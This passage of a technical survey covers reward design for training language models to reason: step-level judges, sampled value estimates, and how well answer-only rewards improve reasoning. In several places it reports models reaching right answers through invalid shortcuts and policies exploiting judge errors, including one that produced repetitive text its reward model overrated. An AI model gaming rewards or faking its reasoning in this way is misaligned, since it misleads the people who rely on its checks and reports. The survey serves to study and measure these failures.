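| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Own solutions with right answers | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
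| Own solutions chosen by answer-trained reward model | Answer-trained reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Human solutions, then steps chosen by step-trained reward model | Step-trained reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Outcome and process feedback produced similar final-answer errors but quite different reasoning errors. One of the outcome-trained model's solutions includes the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reaches the right number. The reasoning error figures are noisy. In the first row, the error is 7.9 per cent if both raters must object and 31.7 per cent if one is enough. In the second row, the corresponding figures are 4.8 and 18.0 per cent.

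The two models also differed in more than where the reward was placed, because the process-trained model saw hundreds of tokens of human reasoning per problem, while the outcome-trained model saw only the answer. The sixth row is more informative about rewards because it used no step labels. Replacing the answer check with a reward model trained on answer labels cut the reasoning error from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent. That reward model agreed with human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers, and expect process and outcome feedback to diverge more in other domains.

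### Rewards for verified reasoning

A more reliable test uses problems in which a program can check every step. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) generates such problems from graphs. Each node is a quantity, and the edges show which other quantities it depends on. A template turns the graph into a word problem about a zoo, a school or a film festival. A parser converts the model's solution back into a graph and marks a quantity as correct if the solution includes it, derives it from the right quantities and gives it the right value. The process score is the fraction of quantities marked correct.

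They trained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what it had seen. They then applied GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 operations, using the reward

$$R=\alpha R_{\mathrm{out}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\mathrm{pv}},$$

where $R_{\mathrm{out}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\mathrm{pv}}$ is the process score. A stricter version gives 1 only if the answer and every step are right. The next table applies these rewards to invented solutions of a problem with 12 quantities.

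| Solution | Answer only | 0.2 answer + 0.8 process | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One invalid step, right answer | 1 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Only the last step wrong, wrong answer | 0 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Right answer with no valid steps | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

The mixed reward scores a nearly complete solution far above a lucky guess, and the answer-only reward does the opposite. The strict reward never credits a lucky guess, but it gives a nearly complete solution the same score as a nonsensical one.

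Adding the process score improved first-attempt accuracy by 4 to 5 per cent on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any in training. The mixture that weighted the answer at 0.2 and the process at 0.8 gave the best balance, and the strict reward brought further gains. The models also made fewer structural errors, such as deriving a quantity from the wrong inputs.

The test counted a solution as correct only if the answer and every step were right. The strict reward trains for this same criterion, so the gain does not necessarily mean that the models reached more right answers. The parser checked these artificial problems without error, but ordinary text would require a trained judge, and a policy can learn to exploit such a judge's errors. All of these rewards give each response a single number, so the benefit came from basing that number on better information, not from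 assigning credit to individual parts of the response.

### Shortcuts on difficult science problems

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for invalid shortcuts in solutions by commercial and open-weight models. Their main sample was 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They call a correct solution a hack if, at an essential step, it uses guessing, recall or search instead of the derivation the problem is meant to test. In one case, a model had to identify a thallium salt from its composition. It recalled thallium sulphate and checked that thallium made up 81 per cent of the mass, but did not calculate the percentage for other candidate compounds.

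A panel of AI judges, which were not told whether the answers were right, found shortcuts in 2.2 per cent of solutions to easy problems, 28.3 per cent of solutions to competition problems and 37.4 per cent of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Among correct answers, the rate on the hard problems ranged from 8.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 44.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, a weaker model included for reference. The other nine models fell between 11 and 29 per cent.

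The panel agreed with human experts on 75.4 per cent of 300 sampled solutions. It missed 39 per cent of the shortcuts the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore treat their shortcut rates as lower bounds. With these error rates, though, the panel would overcount shortcuts wherever the true rate was below about 30 per cent. A separate correction of an earlier judge's figures supports their reading, since it raised the estimates after allowing for how they had chosen the sample.

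The audit's definition of a shortcut covers more than invalid reasoning. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. A model estimated the size of the primes from the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. This counts as a shortcut in the audit, although the final multiplication proves the answer. Such a search may contain no wrong steps, so a reward for correct steps might not discourage it. When Ren and colleagues tried an ordinary step checker on correct solutions, it found errors in 85 per cent of those with shortcuts, but also in 53 per cent of those without.

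Even so, much of the models' accuracy depended on shortcuts. The strictest of four instructions against using them, which also let the models decline to answer, reduced accuracy on a set of hard problems from 41.5 to 33.3 per cent. The share of problems solved correctly without a shortcut fell much less, from 34.7 to 31.3 per cent.

Ren and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning encourages shortcuts, because under an answer-only reward it is always better to guess and check than to give up. They offer this as a conjecture, "without claiming causality", and trained no models to test it. Their comparison of successive model versions is inconclusive, because the results are mixed and many things besides the reward change between versions. Shortcut rates fell from 49.5 to 37.0 per cent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7 to 13.4 per cent between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro,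 but rose from 20.4 to 35.2 per cent between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

### Whether answer rewards also improve reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that answer rewards favour correct reasoning without ever inspecting it. Let $p_c$ be the share of responses with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that such a response has the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for a response with incorrect reasoning. In a large group with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average GRPO advantages are

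$$\text{correct reasoning: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \text{incorrect reasoning: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

If correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does ($\alpha>\beta$), the expected GRPO advantage is positive for responses with correct reasoning and negative for those with incorrect reasoning. Wen and colleagues conclude that $p_c$, the probability of correct reasoning, rises steadily during training. They concede that the assumption can fail, for instance when a bias from pre-training happens to give right answers, and that GRPO may then reinforce bad reasoning.

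A flawed method can gain even when the assumption holds. In the example above, completed valid derivations make up 10 per cent of responses and are always right, while the other 90 per cent are right a third of the time. The average advantages are +1.22 and −0.14, as the theorem requires. But the second group mixes the flawed method, at +0.41, with failed attempts at the valid derivation, at −0.82. Failed and successful attempts at the valid derivation begin with the same idea, so trying that idea has a negative advantage overall. If training shifts the model away from the valid method faster than it improves the model's execution of that method, correct reasoning becomes rarer.

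*DeepSeekMath* tested whether at least one of $K$ responses has the right answer. On this test, a model trained with answer rewards often loses its lead over the base model as $K$ grows. Wen and colleagues object that a model can pass this test by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Their experimental case relies on a new measure, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for "chain of thought"), which requires at least one response with both a right answer and correct reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, checking each response several times.

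On AIME 2024 and 2025, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with a version trained by DAPO on the usual measure, Pass@K, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K all the way to $K=1{,}024$. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. In the researchers' own training run, the share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps, but slowly. Many responses to the easy training questions still contained flawed reasoning after the model was answering most of those questions correctly every time.

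CoT-Pass@K can improve even if the share of correct answers with valid reasoning stays the same. If accuracy rises from 40 to 60 per cent while 30 per cent of correct answers still have flawed reasoning, correct answers with valid reasoning rise from 28 to 42 per cent of all responses, and those with flawed reasoning rise from 12 to 18 per cent. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed roughly this pattern in *FAPO* when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the flawed share of correct responses staying near 30 per cent as accuracy rose. Their results may differ from those of Wen and colleagues because of the model or the judge, which in *FAPO* had 32 billion parameters. Judges are a weakness in both studies. Ding and colleagues found that many judges object to trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions.

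Results from vision-language models are less favourable still. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), answer-only training raised average accuracy on five benchmarks but not the share of responses with both a right answer and consistent reasoning. That share stayed at the base model's 47.4 per cent, compared with 54.7 per cent under a reward that also ranked the reasoning of correct responses. On text problems, *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that the reasoning behind correct answers improved substantially on problems the model could learn but stayed poor on many it could not. Answer rewards therefore seem to produce more valid solutions on some kinds of problem, including competition mathematics, without reliably removing flawed ones.

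Solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning may be useful early in training. When Ding and colleagues gave them the same reward as wrong answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first but ended higher. Their final method gives a reward of 1 to valid solutions, 0 to flawed ones and −1 to wrong answers. A flawed solution therefore has a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber valid solutions, and a negative one when the reverse is true.

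Written reasoning can also be irrelevant to the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at successive points, forced an answer, and compared the answer's probability at each point with its probability after the full reasoning. If the difference is near zero throughout, the answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning began. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with answer-only rewards on 40 tasks, including mathematics, puzzles and matrix manipulation. After training, the reasoning had less effect on the answer in 19 tasks, and in 17 a second model was less able to recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Both measures improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

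On the tasks where both measures ended low, models trained to answer immediately, without reasoning, did about as well as models that reasoned first. An answer reward gives little incentive to improve reasoning that the model doesn't need. Adding either measure to the reward made the reasoning more informative and more important to the answer, while accuracy stayed about the same.

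## Step scores from trained judges

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, so it can in principle give low scores to invalid reasoning that reaches the right answer. It is usually a language model whose next-token output is replaced by a small layer that produces one number. The model reads the problem and solution in a single pass and outputs a score, typically between 0 and 1, at the end of each step. Training it usually requires many example solutions with a label on each step. These labels can come from people, sampled continuations or another language model. One method uses no step labels and trains on answer checks alone.

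### Human labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, the best-known collection of human step labels, built at OpenAI. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems with one step per line. People marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

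For most of the dataset, labelling stopped at the first negative step. In the divisor problem, step 1 would probably be neutral, steps 2 and 3 positive and step 4 negative, and step 5 would have no label. Nobody then has to decide whether step 5 is "correct" when it follows faithfully from a wrong count. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the matching training objective. If $c_t$ is the judge's probability that step $t$ is correct and the first error is at step $j$, training maximises

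$$\log p(j)=\sum_{t<j}\log c_t+\log(1-c_j).$$

For the divisor solution, training raises the scores of steps 1 to 3 and lowers the score of step 4. If a solution has no errors, training raises the scores of all its steps.

Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to estimate the probability that a whole solution is free of errors, then used that estimate to pick one solution from many. This gave the right answer on 78.2 per cent of 500 MATH problems, far more often than majority voting or a judge trained only on final answers. The two judges had been trained on different solutions, so they repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical solutions, using the large step-trained judge in place of human labellers. The model trained on step labels was still clearly better. They never trained a policy on the scores, however, so the result is evidence about choosing between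 solutions and only weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

To save labelling effort, the researchers mostly asked people to label wrong-answer solutions that the current judge rated highly. They estimate that labels chosen this way are 2.6 times as useful as ordinary ones. As a result, only 14 per cent of the labelled solutions reach the right answer, so the dataset probably has few examples of a right answer with a flawed derivation, the case a verifier misses.

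### Labels from sampled continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labellers with sampling. A second model wrote eight continuations from the end of each step. A soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer, and a hard label is 1 if any of them reaches it and 0 otherwise. They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained the judge on the hard labels. They did all the sampling before training the judge, whereas other methods sample continuations while training the policy.

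The researchers checked the method against 160 steps from GSM8K they had labelled by hand. Hard labels from four continuations matched the hand labels 86 per cent of the time. Using more continuations made the hard labels less accurate, which the researchers attributed to continuations that reach the right answer by chance after a wrong step. In the divisor problem, for example, the chance of success after the mistake in step 4 is still 0.10, so at least one continuation succeeds 34 per cent of the time with four samples, 57 per cent with eight and 81 per cent with sixteen.

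### Correct steps and promising steps

PRM800K labels each step by whether it is correct, while Math-Shepherd labels it by whether success is still likely, or at least possible, afterwards. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team argue that a judge trained on labels like Math-Shepherd's is really a value model. The table shows how each method would label the divisor solution.

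| Step | Human label | Average soft label | Chance of a hard label of 1 (eight continuations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the question | Neutral | 0.40 | 98% |
| 2. Finds the key idea | Positive | 0.80 | Nearly 100% |
| 3. Factorises 60 | Positive | 0.80 | Nearly 100% |
| 4. Miscounts the divisors | Negative | 0.10 | 57% |
| 5. Gives 6 as the answer | None | 0 | 0% |

A wrong step can outscore a right one. Once a solution has guessed that half of the 24 divisors of 360 are multiples of 6, nearly every continuation will get 12, so the guess gets a soft label close to 1, while the valid idea in step 2 gets 0.80. On hard problems, valid steps are often labelled wrong. If a valid step leaves the model with a 5 per cent chance of success, there is a 66 per cent chance that all eight continuations fail and the step gets a hard label of 0.

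Which meaning is better depends on what the scores are for. To make answer-only training less noisy, the judge should estimate prospects, because an advantage is a change in prospects. Scores based on prospects don't discourage the halving guess, though. Correctness labels can, but they give the idea in step 2 little or no more credit than the restatement in step 1. Lightman and colleagues got their best results by counting neutral steps as positive, which removes the distinction between the two kinds of step.

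Scores with these two meanings also need to be combined differently. Multiplying correctness probabilities gives the chance that every step is right. Multiplying the soft labels of steps 1 to 3 gives 0.26, which isn't a useful probability, since the chance of success after step 3 is 0.80. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that for judges trained on sampled labels, the last step's score alone worked best for selecting solutions, while the product or minimum of the step scores worked better for judges trained on correctness.

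### How often judges find the error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of whether a judge can locate mistakes. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. The judge must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on fully correct ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores 0. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics labelled the solutions, and a solution was kept only if three of them agreed. About 30 per cent were discarded, so the remaining cases are presumably clearer than average.

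Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used this test to compare sources of labels. For the language-model labels, they asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to check each step of a solution. The last column shows the average accuracy across seven benchmarks when the trained judge picks one of eight solutions. Majority voting scores 66.2 by this measure.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best of eight (%) |
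|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Sampling (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The second and third rows use the same solutions, so the difference of 6.4 points comes from the labels. The human row also uses different problems, and a different model wrote the solutions. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the test, the judge trained on Qwen's sampled labels located 12 per cent of the errors and wrongly reported an error in 46 per cent of the correct solutions. The judge trained on human labels located 30 per cent of the errors and wrongly reported one in 14 per cent of the correct solutions. Missed errors and false alarms would both be expected from sampled labels, which mark some wrong steps as correct and many valid steps as wrong when the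 problem is hard.

Math-Shepherd's data comes last on both measures, but best of eight ranks the other three sources in the opposite order because it counts only final answers. A judge therefore loses points when it correctly rejects a flawed derivation that reaches the right answer. None of these four judges beat a majority vote, so best of eight is a poor guide to the quality of step scores.

The Qwen team then kept a solution only when the labels from sampling and from the language model agreed on where the error was. About 40 per cent of the 860,000 samples remained, and a judge trained on them did about as well as one trained on all the language-model labels. The team's final judges, trained on a larger set filtered in the same way, scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

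These averages somewhat overstate the judges' usefulness, because a judge is most needed when a solution has a right answer but a flawed step. When the final answer is wrong, the verifier already detects the failure. On right-answer solutions with flawed steps, the 72-billion-parameter judge located the error 58 per cent of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels did so 4 per cent of the time. Among the right-answer solutions that Zheng and colleagues sampled, 3.5 per cent had a flawed step on GSM8K and 51.8 per cent did on the harder Omni-MATH.

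*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests finer distinctions. Most of its 6,216 cases are correct PRM800K solutions into which GPT-4o inserted a particular kind of fault, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or a needless detour. People scored 83.8 on the benchmark's overall measure. The best model, Gemini 2 Thinking, scored 68.8, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter judge 68.2 and Math-Shepherd's judge 47.0. On redundant steps, the Qwen judge scored 50.4 and people scored 80.2. The judge's low score is understandable because redundant steps are usually correct, but it suggests that rewarding correct steps would do little to discourage padding.

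Dedicated judges have improved slowly since then. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) still found Qwen's judge the strongest overall in its ProcessBench comparison, although its own method did better on the MATH part. General models that reason before they answer score higher. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 in 2024 with only a prompt, and current frontier models are probably better still. However, these models use more compute because they write out their own reasoning about every solution they score. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge of this type without step labels. The judge reasons in writing and then predicts whether the solution's answer is right. Training rewards only that prediction, but the judge also gets better at checking steps.

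### Why accuracy falls as the policy changes

A judge learns from solutions that some earlier model wrote, and reinforcement learning moves the policy away from that model. Wang and colleagues saw their judge's advantage over majority voting fall within a single training run. Before PPO training, the judge's pick from 256 solutions was right on 37.3 per cent of MATH problems, compared with 35.1 per cent for majority voting. After they trained the policy by PPO on the judge's step scores, majority voting rose to 42.3 per cent, but the judge's pick reached only 41.1 per cent. On GSM8K the judge stayed ahead, though its lead shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original judge was too weak to supervise the improved policy.

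Part of the problem is unfamiliar text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many judges lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. The judge trained on PRM800K held up on 234 recent examination questions, with 72.9 per cent right compared with 61.3 per cent for majority voting. But the model writing the solutions had not changed, as it does during policy training. Labels that stop at the first error are also a poor fit for a policy that learns to notice and repair its mistakes.

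Judges of prospects also go out of date because a step's chance of leading to a correct answer changes with the policy. If the policy learns to recover from the slip in step 4 half the time, the right soft label rises from 0.10 to 0.50, while a correctness label would still be valid. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that sampled labels depend on the model that wrote the continuations and may not suit solutions by other models.

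Training also pushes the policy towards steps that score highly, including those the judge overrates. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies can exploit such errors without reasoning any better.

### Implicit rewards and PRIME

The obvious remedy is to retrain the judge as the policy changes, but fresh step labels are expensive whether people or samples supply them. Cui (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, presents a method called PRIME that needs none. The judge is a second language model $\pi_\phi$, and the score of a token compares its probability under that model with its probability under a reference model:

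$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_t$ is the token, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it and $\beta$ is a positive constant. A step's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. If $\pi_\phi$ gives step 2 of the divisor solution twice the probability that the reference does, the step scores $+0.69\beta$. If $\pi_\phi$ gives step 4 a tenth of the reference's probability, the step scores $-2.30\beta$.

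Training the judge takes only whole responses and their answer checks. The token scores add up to a score for the response, and training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that this total predicts whether the answer is right ($R=1$) or wrong ($R=0$):

$$\mathcal L=-R\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t r_t\Big)-(1-R)\log\Big(1-\sigma\Big(\sum_t r_t\Big)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Every rollout in reinforcement learning already comes with an answer check, so each batch can update the judge as well as the policy. The judge therefore keeps learning from the kind of text the policy now writes, and PRIME needs no separate phase of reward-model training.

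It may seem odd that a model trained on totals should yield meaningful parts. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced the idea, gives a theoretical justification. The probabilities that $\pi_\phi$ assigns to all possible continuations sum to one, and it follows that the running total after token $t$ equals

$$\beta\log\,\mathbb E_{\text{continuations from }\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big],$$

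where $r(y)$ is the total score of the completed response. This is an average over the ways the reference model might finish, weighted towards the best ones. Each token's score is the change in that average, much as an advantage is a change in value. Implicit rewards therefore measure prospects, and the halving guess would do well under them.

The identity guarantees only that the parts agree with the judge's own totals. Those totals have to be accurate for continuations that nobody sampled or checked. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) criticises the mismatch between training the judge on complete responses and using it to score partial ones. The ProcessBench results suggest this objection matters. The two EurusPRM judges, which use the implicit method, scored about 31, and on Omni-MATH the later one reported errors in 81 per cent of the correct solutions. These judges were fixed, so the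 results don't show how well a continually updated one would do. Extra step labels may not easily fix the problem, since adding Math-Shepherd's labels brought no improvement in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*.

Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME raised average performance on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1 per cent over the same model after supervised fine-tuning. Answer-only training would have produced some of that gain, so the figure doesn't isolate the contribution of the token scores. PRIME still depends on a verifier, and *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that the method applies only to tasks with right-or-wrong outcomes.

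### Conditional reward models

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, tie each step's score both to the steps before it and to the final answer. Their conditional reward model predicts $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ makes the first fatal error, given that no earlier step has made one. The probability of getting through the first $t$ steps without a fatal error, and the reward for step $t$, are then

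$$S(t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1-h(k)\big),\qquad r_t=\log\big(1-h(t)\big).$$

The rewards over a whole response add up to $\log S(T)$, where $T$ is the last step, and the model uses $S(T)$ as the probability of a right answer. Suppose it assigns error probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.90 and 0.50 to the five steps of the divisor solution. Then $S(T)$ is 0.05, and the rewards are −0.01, −0.02, −0.02, −2.30 and −0.69, with most of the penalty on step 4.

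Training raises $S(T)$ when the answer is right, and when it is wrong, lowers $S(T)$ and raises the probability that the first error is at the labelled location. That last term is the first-error objective from earlier in this section, with $c_t=1-h(t)$, and $S(T)$ is the same product that Lightman and colleagues used to rank solutions. The main new elements are the explicit link to the outcome and the use of the logarithm as a reward. The error locations improve accuracy substantially. Without them, the model's pick from 128 solutions was right on 38.2 per cent of a set of MATH problems. This rose to 47.6 per cent with a tenth of the error locations and 56.6 per cent with all of them.

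Zhang, Shan and colleagues describe $S(t)$ as the likelihood of eventually reaching a correct answer, but the formula gives the chance that no fatal error has occurred so far. $S(t)$ is 1 before the first step, when the value of the divisor problem is 0.40. No reward can be positive, so step 2 earns nothing for an idea that doubles the chance of success. The model also learned from ambiguous labels. In its training data, from Math-Shepherd, the first "error" is the first step with no successful continuation, and sampling eight continuations would miss the slip in step 4 more than half the time.

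It nevertheless worked well as a reward. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this reward and compared the result with other training methods. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Reward | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 76.2 | 38.6 | 38.0 | 30.0 | 16.6 | 62.5 |
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 57.5 |
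| Conditional model | 77.8 | 40.0 | 39.3 | 43.3 | 23.3 | 67.5 |
| PRIME, with answer check | 81.2 | 29.4 | 40.8 | 26.6 | 16.6 | 72.5 |
| Conditional model, with answer check | 80.4 | 43.0 | 42.1 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 72.5 |

The comparison with the ordinary PRM is the most informative, because both judges learned from the same data. Training with the conditional model gave higher scores on every benchmark, and the policy trained on the ordinary PRM drifted into repetitive text that the PRM scored highly. The conditional model's lead over the plain answer check is much less certain. It is between 1.3 and 1.6 points on the three larger benchmarks, which are the first three in the table. The 13-point lead on AIME24 is four problems out of 30, and adding the answer check to the conditional model cut that lead to one problem.

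## Step values measured by sampling or by the model's own confidence

A trained judge needs labelled solutions to learn from, and its scores become less reliable as the policy changes. The alternative is to use the policy being trained to estimate each step's value. The most direct way is to sample continuations from the step. Other methods need less compute because they generate no new text, and instead calculate how much probability the policy gives to the known answer or how much each token affects the policy's own answer.

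### How VinePPO values a step

VinePPO, which Kazemnejad and colleagues released in 2024 and published in 2025, keeps PPO's clipped update but replaces the critic with sampling. It handles each response as follows:

1. A program splits the response into steps, at line breaks for GSM8K and mostly at line breaks and punctuation for MATH.
2. From each step boundary, the current policy writes $K$ new continuations.
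3. A verifier checks their answers, and the average reward is the estimated value $\hat V$ at that boundary.
4. Every token in a step gets the value after the step minus the value before it. For the last step, the response's actual reward replaces the value after it.
5. PPO updates the policy on the original response only. The continuations serve to estimate values, and the policy never trains on them.

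If four of nine continuations succeed after step 1 of the divisor solution and seven of nine succeed after step 2, every token in step 2 gets an advantage of 7/9 − 4/9 = +0.33. Math-Shepherd samples continuations in the same way but uses them to train a judge. VinePPO resamples from the current policy throughout training, so its values stay up to date.

The resulting policy gradient is correct on average for any $K$, even $K=1$, because the estimate before a step depends only on earlier text, which makes it a valid baseline, and the estimate after the step averages to the true value. The method also relies on being able to return to any earlier point in a response, which a program can do by feeding the partial response back to the model. Most other reinforcement learning tasks can only restart from the beginning.

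Kazemnejad and colleagues tested RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and MATH, after fine-tuning each model on worked solutions from the same dataset. They tuned the settings for PPO and reused them for VinePPO, with $K=9$. DeepSeekMath 7B scored 42.8 per cent on MATH with PPO. VinePPO scored higher than PPO with both models on both datasets, and the difference was larger on MATH. RhoMath 1.1B's accuracy rose as $K$ increased from 1 to 3 to 9.

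The extra sampling makes each training step slower, but VinePPO needed fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy on MATH.

| Model | PPO, seconds per training step | VinePPO, seconds per training step | Reduction in steps | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The figures for the larger model are consistent. For the smaller model, taking one-ninth as many steps, each 4.75 times as long, should cut the total time by a factor of only 1.9, so the reported factor of 3.0 may be too high. VinePPO also saves the memory a critic would use, up to 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model.

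These experiments used PPO with $\lambda=1$, the best setting the researchers found, so they compared VinePPO with an answer-only reward minus a learned baseline.

### Testing PPO's critic

To test the critic's predictions, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations from each step boundary and treated their average reward as the true value. The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of that value rose from a much lower start to at most 65 per cent, compared with 70 to 90 per cent for VinePPO's estimates. The critic often gave high values to nearly hopeless partial solutions and low values to promising ones.

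The researchers also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether each method could identify the best. For much of training, the critic did little better than one-in-five chance, while VinePPO was consistently accurate. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, whereas VinePPO's shrank because the continuations became more predictable. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic partly memorises openings, which vary little, and fails to generalise to the more varied text that follows.

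VinePPO's accuracy of 70 to 90 per cent depends as much on the problems as on the method. Estimates from nine continuations can only be multiples of 1/9. If the true value is 0.50, the nearest possible estimates are 0.44 and 0.56, which are both more than 0.05 away. If it is 0.40, only four successes out of nine give an estimate within 0.05, and that happens 25 per cent of the time. Such high accuracy is therefore possible only if the policy is almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail from most boundaries. This fits the earlier finding that most steps barely change the chance of success.

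### How noisy the sampled gains are

The boundaries where the outcome is still open are the ones that matter for credit, and sampling is least accurate there. One continuation succeeds with probability $V$, so its reward has variance $V(1-V)$, and the average of $N$ continuations has variance $V(1-V)/N$. A step's gain is the difference between two independent averages. Their variances add, which gives a standard deviation of

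$$\sqrt{\frac{V_1(1-V_1)+V_2(1-V_2)}{N}},$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the values before and after the step. The table applies this formula to the divisor solution.

| Step | True gain | Standard deviation, $N=1$ | $N=9$ | $N=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the question | 0 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 2. Finds the key idea | +0.40 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 3. Factorises 60 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
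| 4. Miscounts the divisors | −0.70 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 5. Gives 6 as the answer | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Nine continuations are usually enough to detect a large change in value. The estimate for step 2 has the wrong sign only about 2 per cent of the time. Nine are much less reliable for showing that a step changed nothing. VinePPO leaves steps with an estimated advantage of zero out of the update, but the estimate for step 1, the restatement, is exactly zero only 19 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, step 1 gets a spurious credit or penalty of at least 0.11. Halving the noise takes four times as many continuations.

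With an answer-only reward, the credit for step 1 has a standard deviation of 0.49. Estimating that credit from one continuation per boundary is noisier, using two is about as noisy, and using nine is less than half as noisy. Yet Kazemnejad and colleagues found that VinePPO works well even with one. This is probably because its errors partly cancel. An overestimate at one boundary raises the credit of the step before it and lowers the credit of the step after it by the same amount, whereas an answer-only reward gives every token in the response the same error.

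This pattern may explain one of the paper's examples, in which the model adds 2 to a fraction by rewriting the 2 with a denominator of 7. One routine line gets −0.3 and the next gets +0.4, although Kazemnejad and colleagues consider neither meaningfully wrong or insightful. An unlucky batch of continuations from the boundary between the two lines would produce such a pair of scores.

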